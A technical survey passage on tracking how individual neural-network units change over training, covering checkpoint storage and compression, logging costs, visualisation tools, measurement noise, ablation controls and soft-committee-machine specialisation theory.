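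Checkpoint spacing is the remaining choice. By doubling, 21 checkpoints cover the whole run: step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 262,144, and the final step. With 35 evenly spaced ones, the first after the start would fall at about step 14,000, too late for anything that happens early. But the last gap in the doubling series takes up 46% of the training. Pythia's mixed schedule avoids both problems at the price of 154 checkpoints. (The next section deals with the errors that wide gaps cause.)

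Finally, software can look for exact duplicates and store them once. MISTIQUE did this by computing a short fingerprint of each column of values. This saved almost no space for the network trained from scratch, because every activation had changed at least slightly between checkpoints. It saved much more for VGG16, because Vartak and colleagues had frozen the first 13 layers and trained only the last few. Storing 2 × 2 averages reduced VGG16's data from 350 GB to 58 GB, and removing duplicates reduced it to 6 GB. The method is therefore worth trying on fine-tuned models with frozen layers, but hardly worth using in pretraining.

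### Compressing the saved weights

Weights take much less space to store than raw activations, but saving many checkpoints of a large model still requires a lot of storage. One checkpoint of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, takes 329 GiB. Keeping one every thousand steps would require roughly 30 TiB, according to *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026).

Consecutive checkpoints are similar, so compression methods mostly store the differences between them. *BitSnap* (2025) describes the usual stages: take the difference from an earlier checkpoint, make the result more repetitive, and give frequent values short codes. Many programs take this difference with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) applied XOR to checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and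 compressed the differences to as little as 38% of their original size in later checkpoints.

XOR can make a tiny change in a weight look large. In one common 2-byte format, for example, 1 and the next number below it, about 0.9995, differ in 11 of their 16 bits. Srinivasan Ashok's program, ULPack, instead numbers all representable values in order and stores how many places the weight has moved, which in this example is one. It uses the size of the old weight to predict how long this count will be. Representable values lie close together near zero and further apart for large numbers, so the same change moves a small weight by many places and a large one by few or none. The decoder already has the old weight, so it can make the same prediction without extra information.

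Compressing the difference between BLOOM checkpoints 1,000 steps apart at the end of training reduced it to 33% of the size of the full weights. Over the whole run, the average was 53% for checkpoints 5,000 steps apart and 57% for those 10,000 steps apart. For MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints hold 4-byte weights, the compressed difference between the last two checkpoints was 79% of the full size. The lowest bits of each difference are close to random, and no method can compress random bits. These bits made up 24% of the compressed output for BLOOM's late checkpoints and 82% for MultiBERTs.

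These figures show that dense checkpoints still take substantial storage when saved as differences. Halving the spacing of BLOOM's checkpoints from 10,000 to 5,000 steps made each difference only 8% smaller but doubled their number, so their total size grew by about 85%. At the compression ratio for BLOOM checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, the 35 checkpoints of the model in the budget would shrink from 105 GB to about 61 GB.

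ULPack also takes time to decode, restoring about 39 MB per second on one processor thread, or 77 seconds for a 3 GB checkpoint. Since each checkpoint depends on the one before, reaching the last of the 35 would take about 44 minutes, unless the archive also contains full copies at intervals. ZipNN, an older program, decodes more than 20 times as fast and leaves the 10,000-step differences at 62%. It is probably the better choice for a study that reads the same checkpoints repeatedly. Srinivasan Ashok tested only one of the 72 files in a BLOOM checkpoint and did not test optimiser state, which may compress quite differently.

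Leaving out some checkpoints and predicting them from earlier ones would save more, but this looks unpromising. In BLOOM, once a weight's size before the next change is known, its previous change accounts for only 0.02% of the remaining uncertainty about the size of the next one. Wang and colleagues found similar results for the large weight matrices in Pythia, and found that these matrices were also mostly unpredictable in image networks.

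Lossy methods produce much smaller checkpoints by rounding weights coarsely or setting small ones to zero. Kim and Belyaev (2025) report in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* that their method compresses better than existing ones while keeping the model's performance intact. Preserved performance is the right test for a backup used to resume training, but it is too weak for a study of units, because a network can perform as well as before after some units lose many of their small incoming weights.

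### Reading a value or computing it again

With the weights on disk, nobody has to keep the raw activations, since a forward pass brings them back. MISTIQUE uses a simple rule for choosing between the two. It estimates how long it would take to run the model up to the desired layer and how long to read stored values, and does whichever is faster. To decide whether to store a set of values at all, it computes

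γ = (t_rerun − t_read) × n / S

where n is the number of times users have asked for the values and S is their size in gigabytes. The result is the number of seconds saved per gigabyte, and the system stores the values if it exceeds a limit set by the user.

In 2018, reading saved activations from disk was usually faster than running the model to recompute them. For VGG16's last layer, it was 60 to 210 times as fast. Running the model was sometimes faster, by a factor of up to 2.5, but only for the first layer, whose activations take up a lot of disk space and are quick to compute.

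For the model in the budget, by contrast, recomputing activations is faster than reading them from disk. Reading the 295 GB of activations for one checkpoint at 1 GB per second takes nearly five minutes. Recomputing them on the processor assumed above takes about ten seconds, including loading the weights, so γ is negative and storing them is pointless. The means for 169 constructs take up 0.1 GB and save those ten seconds at every use, so γ is about 100 seconds per gigabyte after the first use. One unit's activations on the whole probe set take up only 2 MB, so they are worth storing for units under close study. The file must then keep each unit's values together, as MISTIQUE's does, or the program has to read the whole file to find them.

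### How much logging slows down training

Recomputation cannot replace a log of the original gradients, at least not without a replay. Garcia and colleagues measured how much such logging slows training in a small image network, SqueezeNet. Recording histograms of all weights, activations and gradients four times per epoch added 180% to the training time. Converting the data into a form that a file can hold took on average 4.3 times as long as writing it. When they moved both jobs to a separate process that worked on a copy of the data while training continued, the overhead fell to 26%.

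Saving checkpoints added much less time, 4.76% on average, or 1.74% with the separate process. Fine-tuning was the exception, because it saves a large model after a very short epoch. In one fine-tuning task, checkpointing every epoch added 91%. Flor therefore compares the time to save with the time to compute and skips checkpoints when necessary to keep the added time below a limit, set at 6.67%.

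Flor's savings on the first run require extra computation at replay. When Flor could skip the loop over batches, replay was 7 to 1,123 times as fast as retraining from the start. Activations and gradients need the full loop, so the speed-up for them depends on the number of processors. With 200 epochs divided among 16 processors, some processors have to run 13 epochs, so the speed-up can't exceed 200/13, or about 15.4.

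Histograms take a lot of resources to log. A rough calculation for a running mean and variance per unit in the budget's model gives a lower bound on the overhead. The arithmetic is negligible. It takes perhaps five operations per activation, or 0.7 million per token, compared with 9 billion for training on that token. Reading the activations from the processor's memory one extra time adds more. At 3 TB per second, reading the 1.24 TB from one step takes 0.4 seconds of processor time, compared with about 94 for the step itself. The slowdown could stay below 1% if the processors never wait for the log, but it can be many times higher if they have to stop at each step until a disk has finished writing.

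### Finding the units worth a look

Even a log that takes little storage and computation is too large for a person to read. Viewing a single statistic for all 147,456 units would take 41 hours at one curve per second, and recording each unit's mean for each of 169 constructs produces almost 25 million curves. Tools for this problem either select a few units by a rule or draw all of them in one picture.

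In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) took the first approach for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained for about 1.2 million steps. Saving everything at each step would have produced several petabytes, so they saved the weights and gradients every 1,600 steps, about 1 TB in all. They considered it impractical to store activations as well. Here the unit is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

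To select what to display, the system records at each saved step whether the network classifies each of 50,000 test images correctly. It flags a step for an image if the result flips there after staying the same over a chosen number of earlier readings, or if it flips there and then stays the same. The system adds up the flags within each class of 50 images to find when the network suddenly learned or forgot that class. For those steps, it uses a prebuilt index to look up the filters whose weights changed most. It displays them in a grid with one row per layer and one column per class, which makes it easy to see filters that recur at several flagged steps.

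This reduces millions of readings to a short list of filters. However, some filters will always rank highest, even if none of them caused the change in the results, and a change spread thinly over many filters would not appear on the list. The natural next step would be to check the list by removing those filters and testing the class again.

DeepTracker shows single filters in a chart with one row of pixels per filter and one column per saved step. Drawn this way, the units in the budget would need a chart about 137 ordinary screens tall. DGMTracker, a related tool for networks that generate images, draws only a sample of the curves, chosen to keep the unusual ones. Liu and colleagues judged that it would not scale to a network of the size they were studying.

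Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, took the other approach. Their method, M-PHATE, draws every unit at every epoch as a point in the plane. It starts from activations on a fixed set of inputs and rescales each unit's values at each epoch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If T(τ, i) is the resulting list of values for unit i at epoch τ, the similarity between two points is

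exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)‖^α / σ^α) for two units at the same epoch

exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖² / ε²) for one unit at two epochs

and zero for different units at different epochs. The width σ adapts to how crowded a unit's surroundings are, and α sets how sharply similarity falls off with distance. The width ε is the same for the whole run, so a unit that changes quickly also moves quickly in the picture. The method then treats the similarities as probabilities of stepping from one point to another and places points close together if random walks from them tend to end up in the same places.

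Gigante and colleagues tried this on a network with three layers of 64 units that learned to recognise handwritten digits over 300 epochs. The points made large jumps at first, then smaller and smaller ones. Towards the end, units that responded most to the same digit clustered together, often with units from other layers. They also trained other networks on one pair of digits after another. In the networks that forgot earlier digits most, this structure collapsed abruptly at each switch to a new pair.

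Such a picture is good for spotting when something happened, but it is a poor guide to which units are alike. Of the ten epochs nearest to a given epoch of the same unit, 95% were still among the ten nearest in the drawing, compared with only 26% of a unit's ten nearest neighbours at a given epoch. t-SNE, a common method applied without regard to time, kept just 6% of those neighbours. Any apparent group of units therefore needs checking against the activations themselves. The rescaling also removes changes in a unit's average and strength, and it is undefined for a dead unit, whose standard deviation is zero.

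*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) adapts the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The method is hard to apply to the whole model in the budget because the similarities between all units within each of the 35 checkpoints would take about 3 TB at 4 bytes per similarity. For a single layer of 6,144 units, they would take only 5 GB.

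## How can real change in a unit be told from measurement error?

Two readings of a unit can differ because training changed the unit or because the readings are unreliable. Repeating a measurement on the same inputs gives the same activations, so it doesn't expose the error. The error comes mostly from how the researcher chooses the prompts that represent a concept, the scale of the scores, the cut-off in a ranking and the spacing of the checkpoints.

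### Measures of change

For a single unit, researchers can correlate its activations at two checkpoints over the same probe set. If the activation on input x is a(x) at one checkpoint and b(x) at the other, with means ā and b̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(a(x) − ā)(b(x) − b̄) / √(Σ(a(x) − ā)² × Σ(b(x) − b̄)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the unit's activations follow the same pattern at both checkpoints. They may still have doubled, because correlation ignores scale. For a unit that rarely fires, a few inputs determine almost the whole value, and for a dead unit the correlation is undefined.

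Other measures compare all units at once. A profile lists one number per unit for a given concept, such as how much more the unit responds to for loops than to the word "for" elsewhere. The cosine between two profiles p and q is

cos = p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

and Wilam converts it into a distance, √(2(1 − cos)), which is zero for profiles that point the same way. Units with large entries dominate both numbers.

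Rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. With n units, no ties and a rank change of dᵢ for unit i, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here every unit counts equally, so the value can fall when thousands of unimportant units change order, even if the important ones keep their positions.

Overlap compares only the highest-ranked units. If S and S′ are the k highest units at two checkpoints, the overlap is |S ∩ S′| / k and the turnover is 1 minus the overlap. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the units, have an overlap of 0.05 on average. Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared units by the number of distinct units across both sets. An overlap of 0.84 is a Jaccard index of only 0.72, so comparing results across the two measures requires converting one to the other.

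### Ten units ranked twice

In this invented example, no score moves by more than 0.07.

| Unit | First score | Second score | First rank | Second rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.98 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.97 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 8 | 8 |
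| 9 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 10 | 10 |

The top three change from units 1, 2 and 3 to units 1, 4 and 5. The overlap is 0.33, barely more than the 0.30 expected for two random sets of three, and the turnover is 0.67. But the cosine between the two lists of scores is 0.9996, and their rank correlation is 0.90. The sets differ so much because the scores near the cut-off are close together.

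The same thing happens in real records, where a third of the units that leave one of Wilam's 5% carrier sets are still in the top 10%. Wilam therefore repeated the analysis with six cut-offs, from the top 1% to a much broader set, and found nearly the same amount of change relative to the maximum possible at each cut-off.

The table can't show whether the small changes are real. If both columns came from the same checkpoint, measured with different prompts, any differences between them would be measurement error.

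### Reading one checkpoint twice

Wilam's method obtains a noise floor in just this way, by reading each checkpoint with two sets of prompts drawn from one design. For a construct such as the for loop, it works as follows:

1. Take eight structurally different versions of the loop, called cores, and place each in 90 different surroundings, which gives 720 prompts. A program draws the names, nesting, length and neighbouring code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
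2. Generate another 720 prompts in which "for" appears outside this role, for instance in a comment or a string.
3. Record every unit's activation at the word "for", standardise it and subtract the mean over the second group from the mean over the first. The result is the profile, and the 5% of units with the largest entries are the carrier set.
4. Repeat the procedure with the same cores in newly drawn surroundings, and compare the results.

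At trained checkpoints, the carrier sets from the two batteries of prompts, which Wilam calls twins, overlap by about 0.84. Each set has 7,373 units, so about 1,180 differ even though the weights are identical. A turnover of 0.16 between two checkpoints is therefore not evidence of change, and a turnover of 0.30 suggests a change of about 0.14 beyond the noise. In an untrained network, the twins' sets overlap by 0.28, well above the 0.05 expected by chance, so the prompts and the architecture produce some agreement without learning.

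Standardising puts units with different habits on one scale. If μ₀ and σ₀ are a unit's mean and spread on ordinary code, an activation a becomes

z = (a − μ₀) / σ₀

A difference of 0.5 then becomes 5 for a unit that usually varies by 0.1, and 0.05 for one that usually varies by 10. Wilam measures μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, since a unit may behave differently on a keyword than on a variable name, or early in a prompt than late. How finely positions are divided affects which units count as carriers. With coarser divisions, the carrier sets overlapped the original ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, often less than the twins' sets overlap each other. Turnover hardly changed, by at most 0.005 when position within the prompt was ignored.

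The twins underestimate the noise because they share their eight cores. Wilam discovered this when he corrected the agreement between readings for twin noise and got values above the maximum of 1 for about 150 of 188 constructs. He now computes error intervals by repeatedly drawing eight cores at random from the eight, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. For 33 constructs, even these intervals are too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5.

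Two readings also give a poor estimate of the noise in any one unit, because they can agree by luck. Wilam reports that 92.5% of the units leaving a carrier set fell by more than the difference between their own two twin readings. A fall consisting only of noise of the same size would still exceed the twin difference about half the time. The 92.5% is good evidence that most departures are real, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is.

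To check whether the calculation could produce a profile by chance, Wilam shuffled the labels of the two groups of prompts and recomputed the profiles. For all 31 constructs he could test, the real profile was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

Natural text is noisier than generated prompts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compared the most important 6.25% of neurons for a subject such as medicine across two samples of text on that subject. The two sets overlapped by 58–74%, so changing the text alone replaced 26–42% of the neurons. The study therefore also checked whether a neuron's importance moved in the same direction on both samples. Between pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, the directions agreed for 71% of all neurons and 89% of those with the largest changes, compared with 50% expected by chance. In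 another model, Instella, the changes in importance during the last stages of post-training correlated at only 0.15 and 0.18 between samples, so most of that movement was probably noise.

### Four ways to misread a series of checkpoints

A noise floor for one checkpoint doesn't protect against errors in comparing many checkpoints. Wilam reports four such errors from his own analysis. He had expected carrier sets to stop changing at some point, and he counted a set as settled once the share of its units that remained at a later checkpoint rose above 70% and stayed there.

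Twelve constructs appeared to settle at the same point, 1.527 trillion tokens, because the checkpoints being compared were closer together near the end of training. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one that had 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, but near the end only the closest of these later checkpoints existed. Sets keep more of their units over a shorter gap. From the same starting checkpoint, one construct kept 61% of its units when the later checkpoint had 1.56 times as many tokens and 72% when it had 1.25 times as many.

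All 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first checkpoint of a side branch of the run, in which the learning rate was gradually lowered. The branch was only 6% as long as the training before it, so its carrier sets never had time to fall below the 70% line. A settling date requires a set to cross that line, so the first checkpoint is not a real settling date for any of them.

A rise in the standardised response doesn't by itself show that the model is responding more strongly, because the raw response is divided by the units' ordinary spread, σ₀, which can shrink during training. If a raw response falls from 2 to 1.5 while the spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the standardised response rises from 2 to 3. The standardised response grew during training for 144 of 169 constructs, and the raw response shrank for 148, because σ₀ was shrinking too. The overall raw response to the for loop fell from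 184.5 to 96.0 between the first and last checkpoints, while the standardised one rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam now uses raw values for the size of a response and standardised ones for choosing carriers.

Turnover doesn't grow in proportion to the gap between checkpoints, so dividing it by the number of steps gives a rate that depends on the gap chosen. At 84 billion tokens, the turnover beyond noise was 0.40 over 20,000–30,000 steps and 0.53 over 50,000–100,000. Using the middle of each range, division gives 0.016 and 0.007 per 1,000 steps for the same point in training. Turnover over 1,000 steps was measured directly only in early training, so Wilam used this division to estimate it for later training, and concluded in a draft that the rate of change was roughly constant. He first tried to correct this with a fitted curve that started at zero turnover for a gap of zero, which is also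 wrong, since the twins already differ by 0.16 at a single checkpoint. Comparing equal gaps after subtracting the noise showed that the change kept slowing.

### Planting a change to see whether the method finds it

The corrected rule requires a checkpoint below the line before the crossing, two checkpoints after it, and agreement between two ways of choosing partners. No construct met these requirements. To check whether the rule was too strict to detect settling, Wilam added artificial settlings to the measured series, along with noise taken from other constructs. He placed the settlings at five points in training between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and tested the rule on 338 altered series for each combination of point and shape (abrupt or gradual).

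The rule detected over 99% of the abrupt settlings at every date. It detected over 99% of the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion, where the record ended before the change was complete. It detected no settling in 338 unaltered series. Its dates were never too early and often late, so they are upper limits on when the settling occurred.

This test checks the dating rule only for the two shapes that Wilam chose, which do not include a set that settles and later begins to change again. It also starts from finished turnover series, so it cannot detect an error in the prompts or the standardisation.

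### Selecting on one text and testing on another

Researchers usually study the units with the highest scores, and those scores are partly due to chance. If the scores of all 147,456 units in OpenCoder were purely random, the highest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above average. That unit's score would fall back toward the average when measured again on new text, and a researcher might mistake the drop for a loss of specialisation.

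Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how far neurons' selectivity scores fall on text that wasn't used to select them. They scored selectivity as the gap between a neuron's mean activation on a concept and on other text, relative to the spread of its activations. For the most selective neurons in one representative model, the score was about 6 on the text used to select them and about 2 on new text. For several concepts, the score on new text was lower than made-up concepts produced. The remedy is to choose units on one text and report their scores on another, at every checkpoint.

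The selection rule also limits what a researcher can find. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily. In all 17 models, a rule that allowed curved responses selected neurons whose activation peaked at some middle value.

New text doesn't help if it has the same bias as the old. Wilam at first found that units leaving one construct's carrier set tended to move to constructs that shared a token with it, at 1.41 to 1.77 times the rate expected by chance. His for-loop prompts often contained the word "range", while the comparison prompts did not, so units responding to "range" entered the for-loop set. When he excluded pairs of constructs with this kind of word imbalance, the rate fell to 0.65 to 0.86 times chance.

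The test set should also stay the same size throughout training, because a larger one leaves fewer units looking dead.

### Repeating the training

Even a perfectly measured change may be specific to one training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same examples, changing only the seed. They recorded which pairs of sparse-autoencoder features were active together and compared the strongest pairs in each model, measuring distance as 1 minus the Jaccard index. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Changing the seed alone could therefore produce a difference more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning.

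A few repeat runs support only weak statistical claims. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond run-to-run variation, the original model would be like one more run, and with k fine-tuning runs, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to differ most from the others. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for four runs, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 runs. A difference no larger than the spread between runs also doesn't prove that training changed nothing, since all the runs may share a small change.

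Differences in hardware can also be mistaken for real change. Chen and colleagues initially found that longer preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, moved more runs outside the normal spread. The count was none of four runs after 12 steps, two after 29 and all four after 60. However, they had computed the readings on different types of graphics processor. On a single type, the counts were three, one and three, so the trend disappeared. Their study concerns learned features, but rounding differences between processors can also push single units across a cut-off.

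Pretraining a large model many times is usually too expensive. For benchmark scores, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. In ten models with about a billion weights each, the variation among those checkpoints closely tracked the variation caused by the initial weights and by the data order. This method is risky for units because their roles may still be changing at the end of training, and the estimate would include that real change as noise.

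### Controls for removing units

Ablation tests whether the model uses a set of units, but removing thousands of units can harm a network whichever ones they are. The basic control is to remove a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express the difference as

(accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

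They draw the control from outside the chosen set and match it to that set in size and mix of component types. They identify the set on 1,000 examples and measure the damage on 200 others.

Comparing a carrier set with a single random set isn't enough. In Wilam's study, a few random sets happened to include units that the model depended on heavily, and the spread among random sets kept growing as he drew more. He therefore ranked each carrier set's damage among 320 random sets. At the last checkpoint, the carrier sets for 8 of the 16 constructs he could test did more damage than every random set. This gives each of the 8 the smallest possible p-value, 1/321 or about 0.0031, which is just low enough to remain significant after correction for 16 tests.

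Random units may still be a poor match. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of small sets of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, also removed two other groups for comparison, random neurons from the same layers and neurons with equally large weights. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared neurons that distinguish two meanings of a word with matched neurons that do not. In models with up to 345 million weights, removing the distinguishing neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the matched ones, but the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1 in models with 12 to 13 billion weights. Matching also matters for questions about membership, because a unit's return to a carrier set is informative only if it is more likely than the entry of another unit that was outside the set at the same time.

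Li and Subramani tested whether a set of components matters for one task in particular by removing the sets belonging to other tasks. With sets of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, this reduced performance on the task almost as much as removing its own set. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but two common methods of choosing the neurons picked largely different ones, with a Jaccard index of 0.16.

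Researchers must also choose what value replaces a removed unit's activation. If the activation is always near 3, setting it to zero gives later layers an input that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may come from that mismatch. Replacing the activation with its mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tried both methods and a third, which substitutes the unit's activation on an alternative input. All three supported its conclusion that removing the neurons for one kind of task harms that task more than others.

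### What correlation with a concept cannot show

A unit can track a concept closely but have little influence on the output. When Wu and colleagues held the most selective single neurons at a fixed activation, the model's text got worse but did not turn to the concept. For image classifiers, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy for any class after its removal. A unit's apparent importance also depends on which accuracy is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit selective for beds whose removal barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on one class.

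Training a classifier to detect the concept in the network's activations doesn't settle the matter either. Wilam did this for 164 concepts using the residual stream. The median accuracy was 65% in an untrained network, 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint and 99.9% at the last. But removing carriers did little damage at the first checkpoint. Across the 16 concepts he could test, it raised the loss by a median of 0.06 more than removing random units did, compared with 0.40 more at the last checkpoint.

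Ablation can also miss a unit's importance. If two units do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, so researchers also need to remove both together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to develop selective units.

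## Why do units that start out alike come to do different things?

At the start of training, the units in a layer differ only in their random weights. If two of them had the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they would receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical, unless dropout or some other randomness affected them differently. Specialisation therefore has to develop from small random differences. Physicists have worked out, step by step, how this happens in one simple network, the soft committee machine.

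### A student network and a teacher network

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a network, the student, that learns from examples labelled by a second network, the teacher, whose weights never change. Both have one hidden layer, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1, so the output is the plain sum of the activations:

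f(x) = Σᵢ g(wᵢ · x), with g(z) = erf(z/√2)

Here g is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The N inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has K units with incoming weights wᵢ, and the teacher has M units with incoming weights Bₙ. Training uses each example only once.

To describe a run, one doesn't need all N weights of every unit. Three tables of dot products are enough:

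Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ (two student units)

Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · Bₙ (a student unit and a teacher unit)

Tₙₘ = Bₙ · Bₘ (two teacher units)

A student unit has specialised when its row of R has one large entry and the others are near zero. The average error on new inputs, ½(student − teacher)², depends only on these tables:

ε = (1/π) [ Σᵢₖ arcsin(Qᵢₖ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ))) + Σₙₘ arcsin(Tₙₘ / √((1 + Tₙₙ)(1 + Tₘₘ))) − 2 Σᵢₙ arcsin(Rᵢₙ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₙₙ))) ]

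Each example moves wᵢ by (η/N) δᵢ x, where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the slope g′(wᵢ · x) times the difference between the teacher's output and the student's. If α is the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps with the teacher change at the rate

dRᵢₙ/dα = η ⟨δᵢ (Bₙ · x)⟩

where the brackets mean an average over inputs. There is a similar equation for Q. A companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, gives these averages in closed form, so a computer can follow the units without training a network at all. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, later proved that the gap between the equations and a real run shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their proof requires a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU.

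### Two units learning from two

Suppose that student and teacher have two units each, and that the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Early in training, the student units drift into a state in which nothing distinguishes them. For K = M, Saad and Solla put this state at

Q = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1))

for every entry of the two tables. With K = 2, this gives Q = 1/3 and R = 1/√6, or about 0.408. Both student units have the weights 0.408 (B₁ + B₂), which point exactly halfway between the two teacher units.

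The values can be checked with the reduced equations that Rosenow and Kühn, in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, set as a university exercise. Up to positive factors, and with K = M = 2, they are

dR/dα ∝ (1 + Q − 2R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − 2R/√(1 + 2Q)

dQ/dα ∝ 2R/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − 2Q/√(1 + 2Q)

At Q = 1/3 and R = 1/√6, the first line is 0.632 − 0.632 and the second is 0.516 − 0.516, so neither overlap changes. The error is the first sum plus the second minus twice the third, all divided by π, which gives the following values.

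| State of the student | Student–student sum | Teacher–teacher sum | Student–teacher sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 1.047 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Plateau, both units alike | 1.011 | 1.047 | 1.011 | 0.0116 |
| Each unit matches one teacher unit | 1.047 | 1.047 | 1.047 | 0 |

A student with two identical units thus has 96.5% less error than one with zero weights. Anyone watching the loss would think the network had nearly finished learning, although neither unit has specialised.

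The remaining error comes from the bend in g. On an input where B₁ · x = 3 and B₂ · x = 0, the teacher outputs about 1.00, since one of its units is close to its maximum and the other is at zero. The two identical student units are each only partway up the curve and together output 1.56. To match the teacher on all inputs, the student needs one unit that follows B₁ and another that follows B₂. A linear network doesn't need specialised units, because its output depends only on the sum of the units' weights, and Goldt and colleagues note that such networks have no transition to specialisation.

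The plateau ends because the symmetric state is unstable. Suppose that unit 1 leans slightly towards B₁ and unit 2 slightly towards B₂, so that the matching overlaps are R + r and the others R − r. To first order this changes neither the error nor Q, but r grows as

r(α) = r₀ exp(ηα/τ), with τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^1.5

which makes τ about 15.2 for two units. Splitting the growth rate by source shows what drives it. Up to a common factor, the teacher's output contributes −0.57, the unit's own output −1.16 and the output of the other student unit +1.94, for a total of +0.21. In other words, unit 1 moves towards B₁ because unit 2 already accounts for a little more of B₂, which changes the error left for unit 1 to correct. If the initial lean had been the other way round, the units would have swapped partners.

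Saad and Solla found that, unless the learning rate is very small, each student unit's weight vector also has a random component perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors. The recorded weights of two units on the plateau can therefore look different even when the units have the same overlaps with the teacher.

### What sets the length of the plateau

Since r grows exponentially, the time it takes to reach a given size depends on the logarithm of its starting value, r₀. With two units and η = 0.1, every tenfold reduction in r₀ adds about 350 examples per input (α) to that time. Saad and Solla started their simulations with overlaps below 10⁻¹², so r would need an α of about 3,850 to reach 0.1. Random weights with N = 10,000 inputs typically give overlaps near 0.01, and r then reaches 0.1 at an α of only about 350. The plateaus in such simulations are thus very long partly because the units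 start out unusually alike.

The time is also inversely proportional to the learning rate when the rate is small, and it depends on the update rule. Vicente and Caticha, in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks* (1997), derived a rule that reduces the error as fast as possible per example, and found far shorter plateaus than with ordinary backpropagation.

Saad and Solla report that when some teacher units matter more to the output than others, the student units leave the plateau in stages, and the most important teacher unit is matched first.

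A separate line of theory covers how much data specialisation needs when the student learns from a fixed set of examples. It describes the student's most probable state after training, but not the path to it. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, student units specialise only above a critical number of examples, and with three or more units the change is abrupt. For ReLU units, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds a gradual change from an unspecialised error of 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. Layer size may matter little, since in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) the learning curves for 10 and a million units coincide beyond the critical point.

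### Students with more units than the teacher

Real networks have no exact match between units and tasks, so Goldt and colleagues gave the student spare units and added noise to the teacher's labels. When they trained only the incoming weights of S-shaped units, M student units each matched a teacher unit, and the other L = K − M had nothing to match. These extra units learned only noise. For a small learning rate and noise of variance σ², the final error is

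ε = (σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

so a student with five units learning from a teacher with two ends with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. The same growth with L appeared when they replaced the random inputs with images of handwritten digits.

Training the outgoing weights as well changed what the spare units did. In one run with five student units and two teacher units, two student units came to match the first teacher unit and three the second. The outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher unit's weight. The student then averages several noisy copies of each teacher unit, and its error falls as units are added. Large students sometimes stayed for a long time with too many units matching the same teacher unit. Redistributing them would have reduced the error only slightly, so the gradient in that direction was small.

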